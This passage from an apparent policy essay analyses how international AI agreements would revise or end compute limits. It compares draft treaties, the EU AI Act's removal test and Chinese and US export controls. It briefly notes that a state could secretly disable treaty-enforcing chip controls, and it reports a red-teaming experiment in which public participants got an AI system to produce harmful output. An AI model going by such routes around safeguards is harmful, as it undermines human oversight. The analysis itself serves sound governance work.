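A simple model shows how much the speed of the technology matters. Suppose the parties add 10 entries a year for ten years and remove none, and that each entry has a fixed chance of becoming obsolete in any given year. If half of all entries become obsolete within h years, the share of the list that is obsolete after T years is:

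1 − (h / (T ln 2)) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

If half the items become obsolete within 2 years of being listed, which is plausible for AI, about 72 percent of the list is obsolete at the end of the decade. If it takes 40 years, which may be closer for toxic chemicals, the share is about 8 percent. The shares could differ this much even if the two treaties had the same rules and equally timid governments.

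The fast-ageing list also stops becoming more useful. After ten years, 28 of its 100 entries still serve their purpose, and after twenty years, 29 of its 200 do. By then, new entries only replace the ones that go out of date, while officials have to enforce more and more entries.

Now suppose the parties review each entry at regular intervals after listing it, and always remove it if it has become obsolete.

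| Reviews | Half obsolete within 2 years | Half obsolete within 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 entries, 72% obsolete | 100 entries, 8% obsolete |
| Every three years | 45 entries, 38% obsolete | 94 entries, 2% obsolete |
| Every year | 33 entries, 15% obsolete | 93 entries, 1% obsolete |

CITES holds its conference about every three years, which is often enough for a list that ages slowly. At that interval, more than a third of the entries on the fast-ageing list would be obsolete even if each review worked perfectly, and the share would be higher with real reviews.

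Nobody has measured how long AI entries last, so the 2-year figure is a guess. Ho and colleagues say that most tests saturate within years or even months, so it may be too long for capability entries. The model also treats an entry as either useful or obsolete, but a compute limit becomes outdated gradually. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a limit reviewed annually would be six times too high just before each review, and one reviewed every three years would be 216 times too high.

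### How the draft agreements would change their limits

Miotti (2023) proposed one of the earliest full drafts in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 operations and regulate those above 10^21. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved. A new international agency would adjust both thresholds and could lift the ban if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build AI at and above the human level.

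Scher and colleagues chose the same figure of 10^24 for their ban two years later, although they estimated that algorithms had become about nine times as efficient by then. If Miotti's treaty had taken effect in 2023 and the parties had never lowered its threshold, it would have permitted much more capable models by 2025. The repeated figure shows how easily people can keep using a round number after its original meaning has changed. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, since both drafts treat their numbers as provisional and nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

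Scher and colleagues would give the final decision to an executive council that starts with two members, the United States and China. Each could veto any change, whether it tightened or relaxed a limit. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

Two governments may reach consensus more easily than the 167 parties to the Rotterdam Convention. But while a deadlock over a list of chemicals leaves control unchanged, a deadlock over a compute limit loosens it as algorithms improve, because the same limit permits a more capable model each year. A government that wanted looser control could get it by vetoing any reduction in the limit. The research restrictions in the draft are supposed to prevent this, so how well the consensus rule protects depends on how well those restrictions work.

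Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for ending the limits altogether, including a closely monitored global project to develop AI and a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They think this could take decades.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such limits should end. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental agreements, including the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that set criteria for when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty could end. Their provisions on ending mostly cover a member that wants to leave early. An AI agreement would therefore have few examples to copy.

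Finke compares seven approaches, judging each by how accurately it tracks the real risk, how easily governments could verify it, how much freedom it leaves them and whether it has worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations tracks the risk best, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. Finke also considers making the absence of AI accidents a condition for lifting the limits. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident, and a period without accidents under strict limits would not show that looser ones were safe.

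Finke proposes postponing the question. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, any member could leave with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

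Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a more technical proposal in *Part III*, a report on AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces internationally agreed rules. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, for example three months. Every state in a group of major states would have to approve new rules, but some of them, such as a majority, could extend the old ones. If too few states agreed to extend them, the chips would stop working or fall back to a strict basic mode.

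| Draft | Who changes the limits | What happens if they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | An international agency, with yearly reviews by the parties | The old threshold presumably stays |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | The old limit stays, and emergency changes lapse after 30 days |
| Finke | The parties, under conditions that a new organisation proposes | The agreement ends after five years |
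| Aarne and Petrie | All of a group of major states | A majority can extend the old rules, otherwise the chips lock |

These defaults probably matter more than the voting rules. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to end the limits only has to refuse every proposal for five years. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, a refusal could shut down AI computing everywhere, so governments would face great pressure to agree. That pressure could also help a state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips, because the shutdown would hurt only its rivals. Letting a majority extend the old rules is meant to reduce this danger.

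Aarne and Petrie also describe the opposite ratchet, in which rules could only become more permissive. After a disaster, governments might accept very strict rules if they knew that nobody could tighten them further. But the parties then could not tighten the rules in response to new dangers, such as better algorithms that could eventually make even the permitted amount of computing dangerous. For AI, a list that can only shrink is probably worse than one that can only grow.

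### What existing laws do about removal

The European Union's *AI Act* (2024) includes a list with a test for removing entries. Its Annex III names high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, and companies that supply systems for these uses have extra duties. Under Article 7, the European Commission may add a use in an area the annex already covers if the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. The Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if removing it does not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

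Removal is therefore harder than listing. If a use becomes less risky over the years, it has to stay on the list as long as the remaining risk is significant, even if the Commission would not add it as a new use. Such an entry might even make the list grow, because the Commission compares new uses with those already listed, and a less risky entry makes the comparison easier to pass.

The requirement about overall protection is harder to interpret. On a strict reading, almost any removal reduces protection a little, because a rule that used to apply no longer does. A more sensible reading is that removing a use that no longer poses a significant risk doesn't reduce protection, but then the requirement adds little to the first one. The procedure is still better than the one for Stockholm chemicals in one respect, because it gives a single institution criteria for removing entries and explicit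 power to do so.

China's draft export controls, by contrast, would let some technologies leave control without review. The Chinese government proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or published papers. A control would therefore end without a vote when a competitor publishes an equivalent method. This suits export controls, which have little point once buyers can get the same thing elsewhere.

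It would suit a safety treaty much less. A method for building a dangerous model does not become safe when someone publishes it, and may become more dangerous because more people can use it. A company could also free its own technology from control by publishing it first. A safety treaty might still drop a published method from its list because enforcement had become hopeless, but the parties should record the removal as a failure of enforcement so that nobody mistakes it for evidence that the method is safe.

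A government can reverse a control on AI within weeks, as the United States has shown. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The restriction lasted 19 days, while the Stockholm Convention gives its parties six months to read a proposed amendment.

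The control was easy to lift because one government decided alone, one company bore most of the cost, and the models ran on servers that the company controlled or could cut off. Only some of these conditions would hold under a treaty. The case is good evidence that controls on AI need not last, but it doesn't show whether lifting this one was wise.

### Loosening too late or too early

Keeping outdated entries on the list wastes inspectors' time. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and approve it in writing. As chips became cheaper, more companies and universities would start such runs. Governments would have to hire more inspectors or have them spend less time on each run, and the few dangerous runs would be easier to overlook. An outdated AI entry can therefore reduce safety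 as well as waste money, which is less true of an outdated entry on a list of species.

The lost benefits are harder to estimate. A strict limit might delay a medical model that would have saved lives. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry, but they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is enough to justify this. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower would reasonably want to loosen the limits sooner, so parties that agree on all the facts about an entry could still disagree about removing it.

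The main reason for caution is that a mistake would be hard to correct. If a treaty raised its compute limit for three months and then lowered it again, the models developers had trained in the meantime would still exist. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models already above their proposed limit by mid-2025. Developers had released many of these for anyone to download, and the draft does not try to take them back. It only limits how much further training people may give them. Quick relisting makes it safer to delist a chemical, but it would do little about a model that thousands of people had already copied.

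Commercial pressure makes early loosening more likely for an AI list than for most treaty lists. Unlike the makers of a long-banned pesticide, AI companies would still be in business and growing, and they could say exactly how much a limit cost them. Finke expects that companies would work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a limit, whether or not this made AI safer. Some companies could also campaign to keep a limit that was no longer needed, if it held back their competitors more than themselves.

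A passed test would be weak evidence in these circumstances. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When anyone could take part, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have done so too early.

The companies also have most of the evidence. Kaplan notes that they rarely publish data such as their loss figures, and outsiders' estimates of Anthropic's compute turned out to be too high. The treaty's technical body would need its own access to training records. Otherwise, it would have to rely on a company's own figures to judge that company's request for looser limits.

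It would be sensible to loosen controls first for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can withdraw them if something goes wrong. Someone might still steal such a model, but keeping it on the servers is much easier to reverse than a public release. A mistake would therefore do less harm, so the parties could act on weaker evidence. A treaty could even use the reversed consensus rule from the United Nations sanctions list for these models.

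For models that anyone can download, waiting for more evidence would usually be better, provided someone is collecting it. The parties could set a deadline for the technical body to report, and publish the report even if they do nothing in response. Without a deadline, a compute limit could stop working years before anyone decided to remove it.
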